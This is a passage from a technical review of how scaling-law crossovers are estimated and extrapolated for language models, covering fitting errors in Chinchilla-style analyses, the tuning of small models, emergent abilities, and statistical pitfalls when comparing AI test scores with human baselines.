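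The claim that mixture of experts always wins is also an extrapolation. By the six-operations rule, none of the mixture-of-experts runs behind it can have used much more than 10^20 FLOP, so the 40-fold saving is five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Krajewski and colleagues found that their law barely changed when they left out the 20% of models with the lowest losses, which supports extrapolating it modestly beyond the tested range. They also assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs, so their law excludes by assumption a late crossover caused by different limits.

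### Crossovers in learning rate and weight decay

Lechao Xiao's *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* contains three crossovers that have training runs on both sides. All three come from language models trained on web text. Xiao measures total computation in exaflops (1 exaflop = 10^18 operations).

Xiao compared two ways of setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the parameters. One was a constant rate of 2/1024, and the other was 2 divided by the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). The models ranged in width from 128 to 6,144. Up to a width of 1,024, the results were nearly identical, with the constant rate perhaps slightly better. At larger widths, the width-adjusted rate did better, by a growing margin.

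The curves have to meet at a width of 1,024 because the two rules give the same learning rate there. If Xiao had fixed the constant rate at 2/512, the curves would have met at 512. The experiment is good evidence that large models need lower learning rates, but the crossover width comes from Xiao's choice of constant rate and is not a property of the methods.

The failure of the constant rate was also easy to misdiagnose. At a width of 3,072, around 100 exaflops, the loss spiked during training. An extra normalization step inside the network removed the spikes and improved the results for large models. This seemed to fix the problem completely, but the constant rate still performed worse than the width-adjusted rate.

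The crossover in weight decay has a different explanation. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. Xiao compared two sets of rules for setting it as models grow. The first came from muP, a method for carrying settings tuned on a small model over to larger ones, and kept weight decay constant. The second reduced both the learning rate and weight decay in proportion to width. The muP version did better on small models and worse on large ones. Xiao attributes this to muP's assumption that models of every size go through the same number of updates. These models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, so larger ones went through more updates, and in Xiao's account the constant decay kept their parameters too small.

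In both cases, the differences between the curves reflect the rules for choosing settings as much as the methods, so a different rule would move or remove the crossover.

### Xiao's failed prediction

The remaining crossover is the most useful one for judging extrapolation, because Xiao both predicted it from small runs and measured it. The base recipe used a standard Transformer with a learning rate from a tuned formula. The modified recipe made three changes:

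- a gated activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) together with a wider layer
- four times the weight decay
- gradient normalization, which rescales the raw update signal to a standard size before the optimizer uses it

In small tests, the modified recipe gave lower losses than the base recipe and was less sensitive to the learning rate. Xiao then increased the models' width and depth together, training each model on 20 tokens per parameter. The modified recipe's advantage shrank as the models grew, and the base recipe overtook it between 200 and 300 exaflops.

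To test whether small runs could have predicted the crossover, Xiao fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to five runs of each recipe, none above 40 exaflops. The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops.

| | Computation (exaflops) | Multiple of the largest fitted run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fitted run | 40 | 1 |
| Measured crossover | 200 to 300 | 5 to 7.5 |
| Predicted crossover | 4,000 to 5,000 | 100 to 125 |

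The prediction was too high by a factor of 13 to 25. A developer who relied on it to plan a 1,000-exaflop run would have chosen the worse recipe. The real crossover occurred at less than 10 times the compute of the largest fitted run, a modest extrapolation by the standards of the field.

The fitted curves meet somewhere between 4,000 and 5,000, but that range is not a confidence interval. Each curve had three free parameters fitted to five points, leaving two degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter. An interval that allowed for the unknown irreducible losses would have been far wider and might have had no upper bound.

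The main problem may be that the fitted curves failed at larger scales, rather than sampling error. The modified recipe deviated from its fitted curve at around 300 exaflops and the base recipe from its own at around 1,000, so the order reversed at about the scale where the first curve began to fail. If a recipe's settings become unsuitable as models grow, its small runs may show no sign of this, and an interval calculated from them would not account for it. Xiao could not identify the cause, but gradient normalization might be harmful at large scale or might need a different learning-rate formula.

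Each law captured the general trend and might have been good enough to forecast one recipe's loss. Xiao contrasts the result with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes accurate predictions over 1,000-fold and even 10,000-fold increases in computation. Those predictions were for one family of models. Choosing between two recipes requires errors smaller than the gap between their losses, which is close to zero near a crossover. Xiao suggests testing at progressively larger scales until a crossover appears or the developer is confident enough to bet on one method.

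### Reusing overtrained models

Sometimes a crossover is too small to detect even with runs at the relevant scale. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied models that train in two stages. A base model first trains on D1 tokens. It then trains on D2 more, either on a new subject such as code or after the researchers have enlarged it. One way to enlarge a model is stacking, which copies its layers and puts the copies on top. From more than 450 runs they derived the law

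L = A × D1^(-α1) × D2^(-α2 + α3 ln D1) + E

A longer first stage gives the second stage a better start but a flatter slope. The evidence for the flattening is strong. For stacked models of twice the original size, the law predicted losses left out of the fit with a typical error of 0.0028, compared with 0.0078 without the α3 term, which represents the flattening.

The same term implies a crossover. Collecting the powers of D1 gives D1^(-α1 + α3 ln D2), whose exponent is zero when ln D2 = α1/α3. At that second-stage length, the length of the first stage makes no difference, and beyond it, a longer first stage makes the final model worse.

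Liew and Kato fitted coefficients for stacking across model sizes and found 0.087 for α1 and 0.003 for α3. Their ratio is 29, which implies a crossover at about 4 trillion tokens. But 0.003 is rounded. The crossover is at 60 billion tokens if the unrounded value is 0.0035, and at 1.3 × 10^15 tokens if it is 0.0025.

Liew and Kato looked for the crossover by stacking a model of 15 million parameters and continuing training to nearly 2,000 tokens per original parameter. They repeated the last part of training with three random seeds to estimate the noise. The table compares the shortest and longest first training stages.

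| Second-stage tokens (billions) | Loss after a first stage of 0.29 billion | Loss after a first stage of 9.2 billion | Estimated error per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 3.0700 | 3.0739 | 0.0013 |
| 18.5 | 3.0556 | 3.0639 | 0.0040 |
| 27.7 | 3.0558 | 3.0540 | 0.0057 |

The model with the shorter first stage is ahead in the first two rows, as the law predicts beyond the crossover, but slightly behind in the last row. The gaps are about 2.1, 1.5 and 0.2 times their standard errors, so the reversal could easily be noise. Liew and Kato concluded that they had no clear evidence for the crossover.

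Liew and Kato also stacked a model of 0.5 billion parameters and trained it on up to 258 billion more tokens. The longer first stage stayed ahead throughout, but its lead over the shortest one fell from 0.0083 at 148 billion tokens to 0.0043 at the end. A straight line fitted to the four measured leads against the logarithm of tokens reaches zero at about 460 billion tokens. If the readings are independent and have the errors that Liew and Kato estimated, the line's slope is only 1.5 times its standard error. By Fieller's method, the crossover could then come anywhere above about 275 billion tokens, or may never come.

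Developers also need to know when to stop reusing old models and train from scratch. Liew and Kato compared models with a billion parameters and found that stacking worked better for short training runs, but training from scratch eventually overtook it. They extrapolated their scaling laws to a model with 100 billion parameters and obtained a threshold of 13 trillion tokens for each stage. That model is about 100 times larger than their largest base model, so the threshold needs the same caution as the other extrapolated crossovers.

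### Ensembles and the irreducible loss

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, asked when an ensemble of two models of a given size does better than one model twice as large trained on the same data. Both options need about the same computation.

Averaging two models' predictions lowers the loss because the models disagree and some of their errors cancel. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this reduction the spread. As models grow, the spread shrinks more slowly than the benefit of doubling a model's size, so if both scaling laws continue to hold, two averaged models will eventually have a lower loss than one model twice the size.

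For Pythia, the loss exponent was 0.191 and the spread exponent was 0.138, a difference of only 0.053. The crossover is estimated by raising a ratio of fitted coefficients to the power 1/0.053, or about 19, so a 10% error in that ratio changes the estimate sixfold.

Extrapolating the benefit of a larger model requires knowing the irreducible loss, although measuring the spread does not. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss of 0.317 per byte of text, but values from 0.260 to 0.352 allowed a nearly equally good fit. They lowered the upper limit to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already achieved that loss on the same text, and the irreducible loss can't be higher. They then recalculated the crossovers across the remaining range. The sizes below are parameters per model in the larger ensemble.

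| Models and basis of comparison | Crossover | Lowest value | Highest value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same data | two models beat one | 2.9 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 550 |
| DataDecide, same computation | two models beat one | 2.0 × 10^10 | 7.5 × 10^11 | 38 |
| Pythia, same data | three models beat two | 1.7 × 10^14 | 9.8 × 10^17 | 5,800 |
| DataDecide, same computation | three models beat two | 1.3 × 10^12 | 6.2 × 10^14 | 480 |

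DataDecide is another family of openly available models. For Pythia, even the lowest value is about 7,000 times the 410 million parameters of the largest models in the spread fit. The ranges also reflect uncertainty in only one number and, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues state, leave out the other fitting errors and the risk that the laws stop holding. The true uncertainty for the first row is therefore larger than a factor of 550.

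The evidence supports the direction of the trend better than the location of any crossover. On ordinary web text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger single model, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. On specialized material such as chess games, music notation and formal proofs, the models' predictions differed more, and many ensembles already had a lower loss than the larger model.

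The result also depends on what counts as an equal budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged two DataDecide models of 371 million parameters each. The pair's loss was 0.0056 lower than that of a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data, with a 95% interval from 0.0035 to 0.0077. It was 0.00002 lower than that of a single 598-million-parameter model trained on more data to match the pair's total computation, with an interval from -0.0012 to 0.0014. These intervals cover variation in the test text but not in training, and the models had stopped at different stages of their learning-rate schedules.

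## How the range and number of experiments change a scaling estimate

With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. When loss is plotted against training computation, small models have the lowest loss at first, and progressively larger models do better as computation increases. Finding the best model size for each budget therefore requires locating the crossover points between these curves. Two influential studies did this and got very different answers. Later re-analyses have traced most of the difference to particular choices in the experiments.

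### The dispute over model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They put the exponent at about 0.50, which means model size and data should grow at the same rate. If computation increases a thousandfold, the best model becomes 155 times as large under Kaplan's exponent and 32 times as large under Hoffmann's.

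Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The comparison showed that Gopher was too large for that amount of computation, but two runs couldn't determine the best model size. The team's estimates of that size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

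The difference in range looked like a possible explanation, since many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters and most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which didn't match the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), with more than 900 training runs at roughly Kaplan's scale. The runs covered 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from Kaplan's setup and corrected one thing at a time, on two sets of web text.

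| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | 95% interval | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.864 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to run length | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.574 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.518 |

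The first row is comparable to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text used in each training update). The adjustment lowered their exponent to 0.73, which Porian and colleagues also reproduced, getting 0.717.

Kaplan's count of computation left out the output layer, which turns a model's internal values into probabilities for the next token. This understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the entire best training run for some small ones. Those models needed extra data to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets and then seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. The fixed batch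 size left small models with only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference.

All three faults changed the exponent because they did the most harm at small scale. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* by deliberately corrupting the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding a constant to every count changed the curve's slope, because an extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model but adds only 0.25% to a model of 16 billion. As the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the exponent for model size in the loss formula rose from 0.20 to 0.48. Random errors mainly widened the intervals.

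Because the published parameter counts for Hoffmann's models differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with each set. Both fits still gave an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

A reader could not have told from the statistics in Porian's first row that the exponent was wrong. Its interval misses the final value by more than 20 times its own half-width, yet the straight line fitted the points with an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.999. The two datasets agreed to within 0.03 at every step, so repeating the experiment on different text would have produced nearly the same wrong exponent.

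### Hoffmann's implausibly narrow interval

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways:

- Approach 1 took the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each budget. It gave 0.50, with an 80% interval from 0.488 to 0.502.
- Approach 2 compared models of different sizes at each of nine fixed budgets. It gave 0.49, with an interval from 0.462 to 0.534.
- Approach 3 fitted one formula to all the runs. It gave 0.46, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

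The formula in Approach 3 was

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The best model size then grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). The resulting interval was only 0.001 wide and excluded the estimates from both of the other approaches.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in one of Hoffmann's charts. They excluded five outliers and refitted the formula to the rest. They estimated a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.046 wide. When extrapolating to 1,000 times more compute, that width alone makes estimates of the best model size vary by a factor of 1.4. The width of Hoffmann's published interval would make them vary by less than 1%.

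Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded the ratio of the two widths to 50 and concluded that an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would need about 240 × 50², or 600,000, runs (their abstract says over 600,000). Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. The requirement depends on rounding. A ratio of 46 gives about 510,000 runs, and if the published limits were 0.002 apart before rounding, about 130,000 would be enough, which is still more than 250 times the number Hoffmann and colleagues probably made.

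The cause was a fault in the fitting procedure, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. The software averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value it was minimizing so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. It also stopped early on every bootstrap sample, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the estimates were nearly identical. Correcting the fault also changed the central estimate at Chinchilla's scale from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the other two approaches.

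*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the same chart more precisely and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around a central estimate of 0.50. The narrow interval reappeared when each bootstrap fit started from the original solution instead of running independently. Readers can apply Besiroglu's arithmetic to any published interval by estimating the width that the scatter and number of runs should produce, then calculating how many runs the reported width would need.

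### Bias in Chinchilla's Approach 2

Hoffmann's second approach has become one of the most popular, partly because it needs only simple fits. At each budget, researchers train models of several sizes and plot loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a valley, so researchers fit a parabola to them and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They then fit a power law to the best sizes across all the budgets.

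*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can give wrong answers even when the data contain no noise. Unless α and β are equal, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, so a symmetric parabola fitted to it has its lowest point slightly to one side of the true minimum. If the tested sizes are centred on the optimum at every budget, the shift is the same each time, so the estimated exponent is correct but every predicted size is off by the same factor.

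A wider spread of model sizes increases this error. Czech and colleagues generated perfect data from Hoffmann's published formula and extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP. The predicted number of training tokens was 0.3% too low when sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% too low when they ranged from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. For an invented formula in which α was three times β, the corresponding errors were 1.7% and 23%.

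Narrow grids have a different weakness because researchers don't know the optimum in advance. If they centre a narrow grid in the wrong place, few of its points fall near the true minimum. If the misplacement grows with the budget, the exponent is also wrong, and the error increases with extrapolation. The two kinds of error can cancel or add up, and they reached 35% in the worst simulated case.

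Czech and colleagues extracted the data behind Meta's Llama 3 scaling study from its charts. Approach 2 gave a training-token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula. The researchers estimated that using this count would waste 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small compared with the error in the token count because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. When the researchers removed budgets with badly centred grids or very flat loss curves, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

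The estimate of waste assumes that the full formula is correct. *Skaling* compared that formula with one in which model size and data interact. Both fitted the interior of the data well, but their estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed 100-fold at the compute budgets of the largest current models. Fitting one formula more carefully would not reveal such a disagreement.

### How much tuning small models need

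Small models take little enough compute that researchers can train hundreds of them, but many researchers have found that they give unreliable scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues tested whether the models themselves or the way researchers tune them caused this. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for interim checks, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew settings at random, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and they tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes.

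They then repeated the fit using only some of those combinations:

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible scaling law |
| 16 | law not yet clear enough to estimate |
| 64 | law visible, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | accurate law |

Small models need so many trials because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Four random tries have a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Even a margin of 0.1 is far too loose for estimating scaling, since the final law predicted the losses of the 268-million-parameter models to within about 0.0045.

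Light tuning thus makes small models look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of scale, the same kind of bias Porian and colleagues found. A formula in Lourie's appendix for a straight line on a log scale gives the size of the effect. Suppose a line is fitted to results at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and used to predict the loss at 268 million. If poor tuning raises the smallest model's loss by 1%, the prediction is 1.1% too low. The same error at 34 million parameters makes the prediction 1.6% too high.

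The number of trials needed also depends on how many settings independently affect the loss. In Lourie's noise-free calculation, 100 trials with two such settings get as close to the best loss as 14 trials with one, or 858 with three. As Lourie and colleagues' models grew, the effective number of such settings fell to about one. Comparisons between methods can therefore be misleading, because one method may be harder to tune than the other. For the two placements of normalization layers described earlier, Lourie and colleagues tried 128 combinations per size for the "before" design. They tried about 512 for the "after" design at the two smaller sizes, and its scaling law still looked as if it could improve with more tuning. If both designs had been tuned equally, the "after" design would have looked worse at small scale, and a crossover could have appeared at larger scale only because tuning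 became easier.

Lourie and colleagues found that how parameters are counted made little difference. This seems to contradict Porian and colleagues' finding only because the two groups asked different questions. A law can predict loss well in terms of its own parameter count and still give the wrong split between model size and data.

With full tuning, the law extrapolated well from 34 to 268 million parameters. That is an eightfold increase in size and about a 64-fold increase in computation, because the data grew in proportion to size. Predictions for even larger models depend increasingly on the irreducible loss, which is uncertain when estimated from models this small.

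### Range, repetition and variety

"More experiments" can mean a wider range of scales, more repetitions at the same scales, or a greater variety of settings, and each reduces a different kind of error.

A wider range of budgets reduces the slope error. When Porian and colleagues added larger budgets to their analysis, the estimated exponent became steadily more accurate and its interval narrower. A wider range can also show that the formula is wrong. Hoffmann's largest runs revealed a slight bend in the trend of the best model size, which suggested that a straight power law would still recommend models that were too large. Experiments that stop before the bend can't reveal it, as in Xiao's failed prediction.

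Repeating the experiments averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct the errors caused by the missing output layer, the long warm-up or the asymmetric loss curve, because those errors are the same in every repeat. If the estimate is biased, repetition narrows the interval around the wrong value and makes the result more misleading.

Varying the experimental settings can expose these biases, but only if researchers vary the setting that causes them. Porian and colleagues learned little about the exponent by changing the dataset, whereas changing the warm-up moved it by 0.1. Searching for good settings can take as much compute as the main experiment. Their tuning took 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10^20 for one scaling experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule. In hindsight, they judged that a search using 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP would have led them to similar settings.

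The choice of model sizes and data amounts can matter more than the number of runs. *Skaling* tested a design that varies the amount of data only for the smallest models and varies model size only for the shortest runs. On one collection of runs, this design used about a tenth of the computation of the full grid. The table shows its average error in predicting runs with both larger models and more data.

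| Formula | Full grid | Cheap design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Hoffmann's) | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| *Skaling* | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The low-compute design worked well with the new formula and badly with the standard one, so researchers can't judge a design without also choosing a formula. That design includes no models that are both large and trained for a long time, so the formula has to supply the interaction between size and data.

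### Thresholds on a coarse grid of model sizes

Some claims concern a skill that seems to appear at a certain scale. Suppose a developer tests models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and they solve 5% and 60% of a set of problems. If success rises steadily with size, it passes 50% somewhere between those sizes. The two models differ by a factor of 8.75 in size and, if training data grows in proportion, by a factor of about 77 in training computation. A reported threshold of 70 billion parameters would therefore reflect which model sizes the developer chose to test.

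Testing a model near 24 billion parameters, the midpoint on a log scale between 8 and 70 billion, would narrow the bracket to a factor of about 3. Testing another at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change would narrow it to 1.7. Testing more models at 8 and 70 billion parameters would show that the difference between the two sizes is real but would not narrow the bracket. Some repetition is still necessary, because a skill might appear in only some of the training runs at a given size.

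The scoring rule also affects where a threshold appears. In the invented example below, the share of tokens a model gets right rises by ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in computation. An answer is correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 50% | 0.1% |
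| 10^21 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10^22 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10^23 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10^24 | 90% | 34.9% |

On a set of 100 questions, models at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give about 0, 3 and 35 correct answers on average. A researcher who tested only these models could easily conclude that the skill emerges suddenly after 10^22 FLOP, although the underlying improvement is steady. The share of fully correct answers reaches 10% at about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. If the answers had 20 tokens instead of ten, reaching 10% would take almost ten times as much compute.

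In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if it was absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in performance came from scoring rules that give no credit for partial success. With smoother measures, the same models often improved gradually.

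Later work supports part of each position. Lourie and colleagues, summarizing research up to 2026, report that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then improves. The threshold for a fully correct answer also still matters, since a user who needs a working program gains little from one that is 90% correct. A smooth metric helps predict when models will reach that threshold.

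The share of tasks that improve predictably depends on a judgement. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at charts for 46 tasks and classified 18 of them, or 39%, as predictable and two as sudden breakthroughs. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, gave the same charts to OpenAI's o3 model with instructions of varying strictness. o3 labelled 3 tasks predictable under the strictest instructions and between 23 and 30 under the others. Two runs with identical instructions gave 24 and 30. An AI model's labels aren't a substitute for a panel of experts, but the spread shows that the 39% figure needs a numerical rule for what counts as predictable.

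### When to pool different experiments

Pooling experiments helps when they share the quantity that researchers want to estimate. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on the same data had similar scores on a task when they had the same loss, even if they differed in size, architecture or training length. Researchers can therefore plot task scores against loss and use all these models to fill the gaps in a coarse grid. This gives a threshold in loss, which a scaling law can convert into the amount of computation a particular design needs. Mixing in models trained on different data would disrupt the relationship between loss and score and make the threshold less clear.

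Pooling is misleading when each setting has its own crossover and the analyst reports only the average. Suppose we know that method B overtakes method A at exactly the following points on five datasets.

| Dataset | Crossover (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^21 |
| 2 | 10^21.5 |
| 3 | 10^22 |
| 4 | 10^22.5 |
| 5 | 10^23 |

The average on a log scale is 10^22. If the datasets are a random sample from a population with normally distributed log crossovers, the 95% interval for the population average runs from about 10^21 to 10^23. A developer with a new dataset needs the interval for the next crossover, which runs from about 4 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^24. With 20 datasets and the same spread, the interval for the average would shrink to a factor of 2.3 either way, but the interval for a new dataset would still extend by a factor of about 50 either way. Extra runs on the original five datasets would change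 neither interval.

Adding a term to the scaling formula can sometimes account for the difference between settings. Krajewski and colleagues did this for mixture-of-experts models by including training length, which Clark and colleagues had held fixed. When no such term is available, separate estimates for each setting are safer, and a large gap between them is itself a finding.

Some runs belong to a different regime, and the fit should exclude them. Kaplan and colleagues found a bump in their loss curve where the best models changed from one layer to two, and excluded the one-layer models. Lourie and colleagues also required at least two layers, because one-layer models can't form induction heads, the internal mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on very little data for their size, whose losses were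 up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets.

Exclusions like these also let analysts choose the answer they prefer. Besiroglu and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their comparison with the five runs included, and Hoffmann's published fit still failed. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest training lengths because this improved predictions for their mid-sized models, then tested the final law on the larger models they had set aside.

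## Tests taken by both people and AI systems

The human baseline is an estimate based on particular people who took the test under particular conditions. If a model's score rises ten points a year, a five-point error in the baseline moves the estimated crossover date by six months.

### What "matches" can mean

Suppose five experts take a test of 50 yes-or-no questions. Each has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A model could be said to match them at any of these scores:

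| Standard of comparison | Score needed |
|---|---|
| The average expert | 80% |
| The best of the five on this test | about 87% |
| A majority vote of the five | 94% |
| At least one of the five is right | over 99.9% |

A model that scores 88% is well above the average expert but below the experts' combined vote. All five experts are equally good, so the best expert's seven-point lead is due to chance. With 5,000 questions, that lead would shrink to less than one point.

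Whether a model matches human performance on a test can depend on the choice of human baseline. *TasteBench* (2026) tests predictions of how people will rate food products. Accuracy is the share of product pairs that a person or model ranks in the same order as the average ratings from the rest of a human panel. The median of 627 untrained panelists scored 65.0%, and a quarter of them scored 75% or more. The best model scored 66.1% on the same kind of pairs. On a wider set of pairs it scored 68.3%, about as accurate as the combined ratings of two panelists. The practical ceiling is about 82.5%, judging by how well two halves of the panel agree with each other.

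The choice of questions can also decide the result. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench has 99 bioinformatics questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, the company called 76 of them "human-solvable" because at least one of up to five experts answered correctly. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on those and 29.6% on the 23 that no expert solved.

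The 76 questions are those that at least one expert solved, so the experts' combined score is 100% on them and zero on the other 23. Across all 99, the model averages about 70% and the experts' combined score is 77%. Neither comparison is fair, because the model's score is an average over five attempts, while the experts' score counts a question if any expert solved it. A fair comparison would use the average score of individual experts, or credit the model with every question it solved at least once.

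### Weaknesses in published human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of general-purpose AI models, using a checklist drawn from measurement theory and research on AI evaluation. They found that the methods were not rigorous enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, and that researchers did not document them well enough. They conclude that such baselines are a weak basis for the frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

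*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) describes several earlier tests based on detective stories, which show both problems. For True Detective, the human accuracy of 40% to 60% comes from solve rates on a puzzle website, and the test's creators don't state how many people took part or what their backgrounds were. GPT-4 scored 38%, which might be just below a typical adult's score or far above it, because people who visit puzzle websites are probably better at puzzles than most. For another test, WHODUNIT, GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of stories, but there are no human scores to compare this with.

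*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, lists details that would help readers, including the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

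Suppose a model answers 86% of 200 questions correctly and people answer 88% correctly. The difference is 2 points in people's favour. If all the answers are independent, its standard error is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

The model therefore scored 2 points below people, with a 95% interval from 8.6 points below to 4.6 above. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the model could still be 8 points worse than people, so the result doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

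On a test with only 50 questions, a model scoring 76% and people scoring 88% would show no significant difference, because the margin of error would be 15 points. A developer who wrongly treats a non-significant result as parity can therefore claim parity by using fewer questions.

Equivalence testing assumes that a model and people differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, ideally before seeing the results. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out the model being worse than people by the margin or more, and the other checks whether they rule out the model being better by that much. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

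The 200-question example does not show equality within 3 points, because its 90% interval runs from 7.5 points below the human score to 3.5 above. Showing it would take about 680 questions even if the model and people had both scored 87%, and about 6,100 if the measured gap stayed at 2 points.

A researcher who wants to show only that a model is nearly as good as people, or better, can ignore the upper limit and use the lower one. In the example, the lower limit is 7.5 points below people, so that claim also fails.

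The margin needs a practical justification. A drop in accuracy from 88% to 85% raises the share of wrong answers from 12% to 15%, which is a quarter more mistakes. That increase may be acceptable in a quiz but not in medical screening.

The width of the interval also depends on how the researchers collected the human answers:

| Human answers | 95% interval for the model minus people |
|---|---|
| 200 independent answers | -8.6 to +4.6 points |
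| One answer to each question the model answered, compared in pairs | -7.2 to +3.2 points |
| Five people of varying ability, 40 answers each | -9.9 to +5.9 points |

The second row assumes that the model alone was right on 12 questions and people alone on 16. Pairing helps because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, and this shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared. The third row assumes that people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. Two hundred answers from five people contain less information about people in general than 200 answers from 200 people, because a few unusually good or bad participants can shift the average. Asking the same five people more questions would not remove the error that comes from who was sampled.

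### Five students and the 98th percentile

A percentile is harder to estimate than an average because it also depends on how widely human scores vary. Leelawat and Griffin are unusually open about this difficulty. For their benchmark, they adapted a detective board game into 11 cases with 37 questions. The player reads an introduction, visits locations in any order to collect clues, and answers the questions again after each visit. Each answer gets up to 3 points, and the overall score rewards both solving the case and solving it early.

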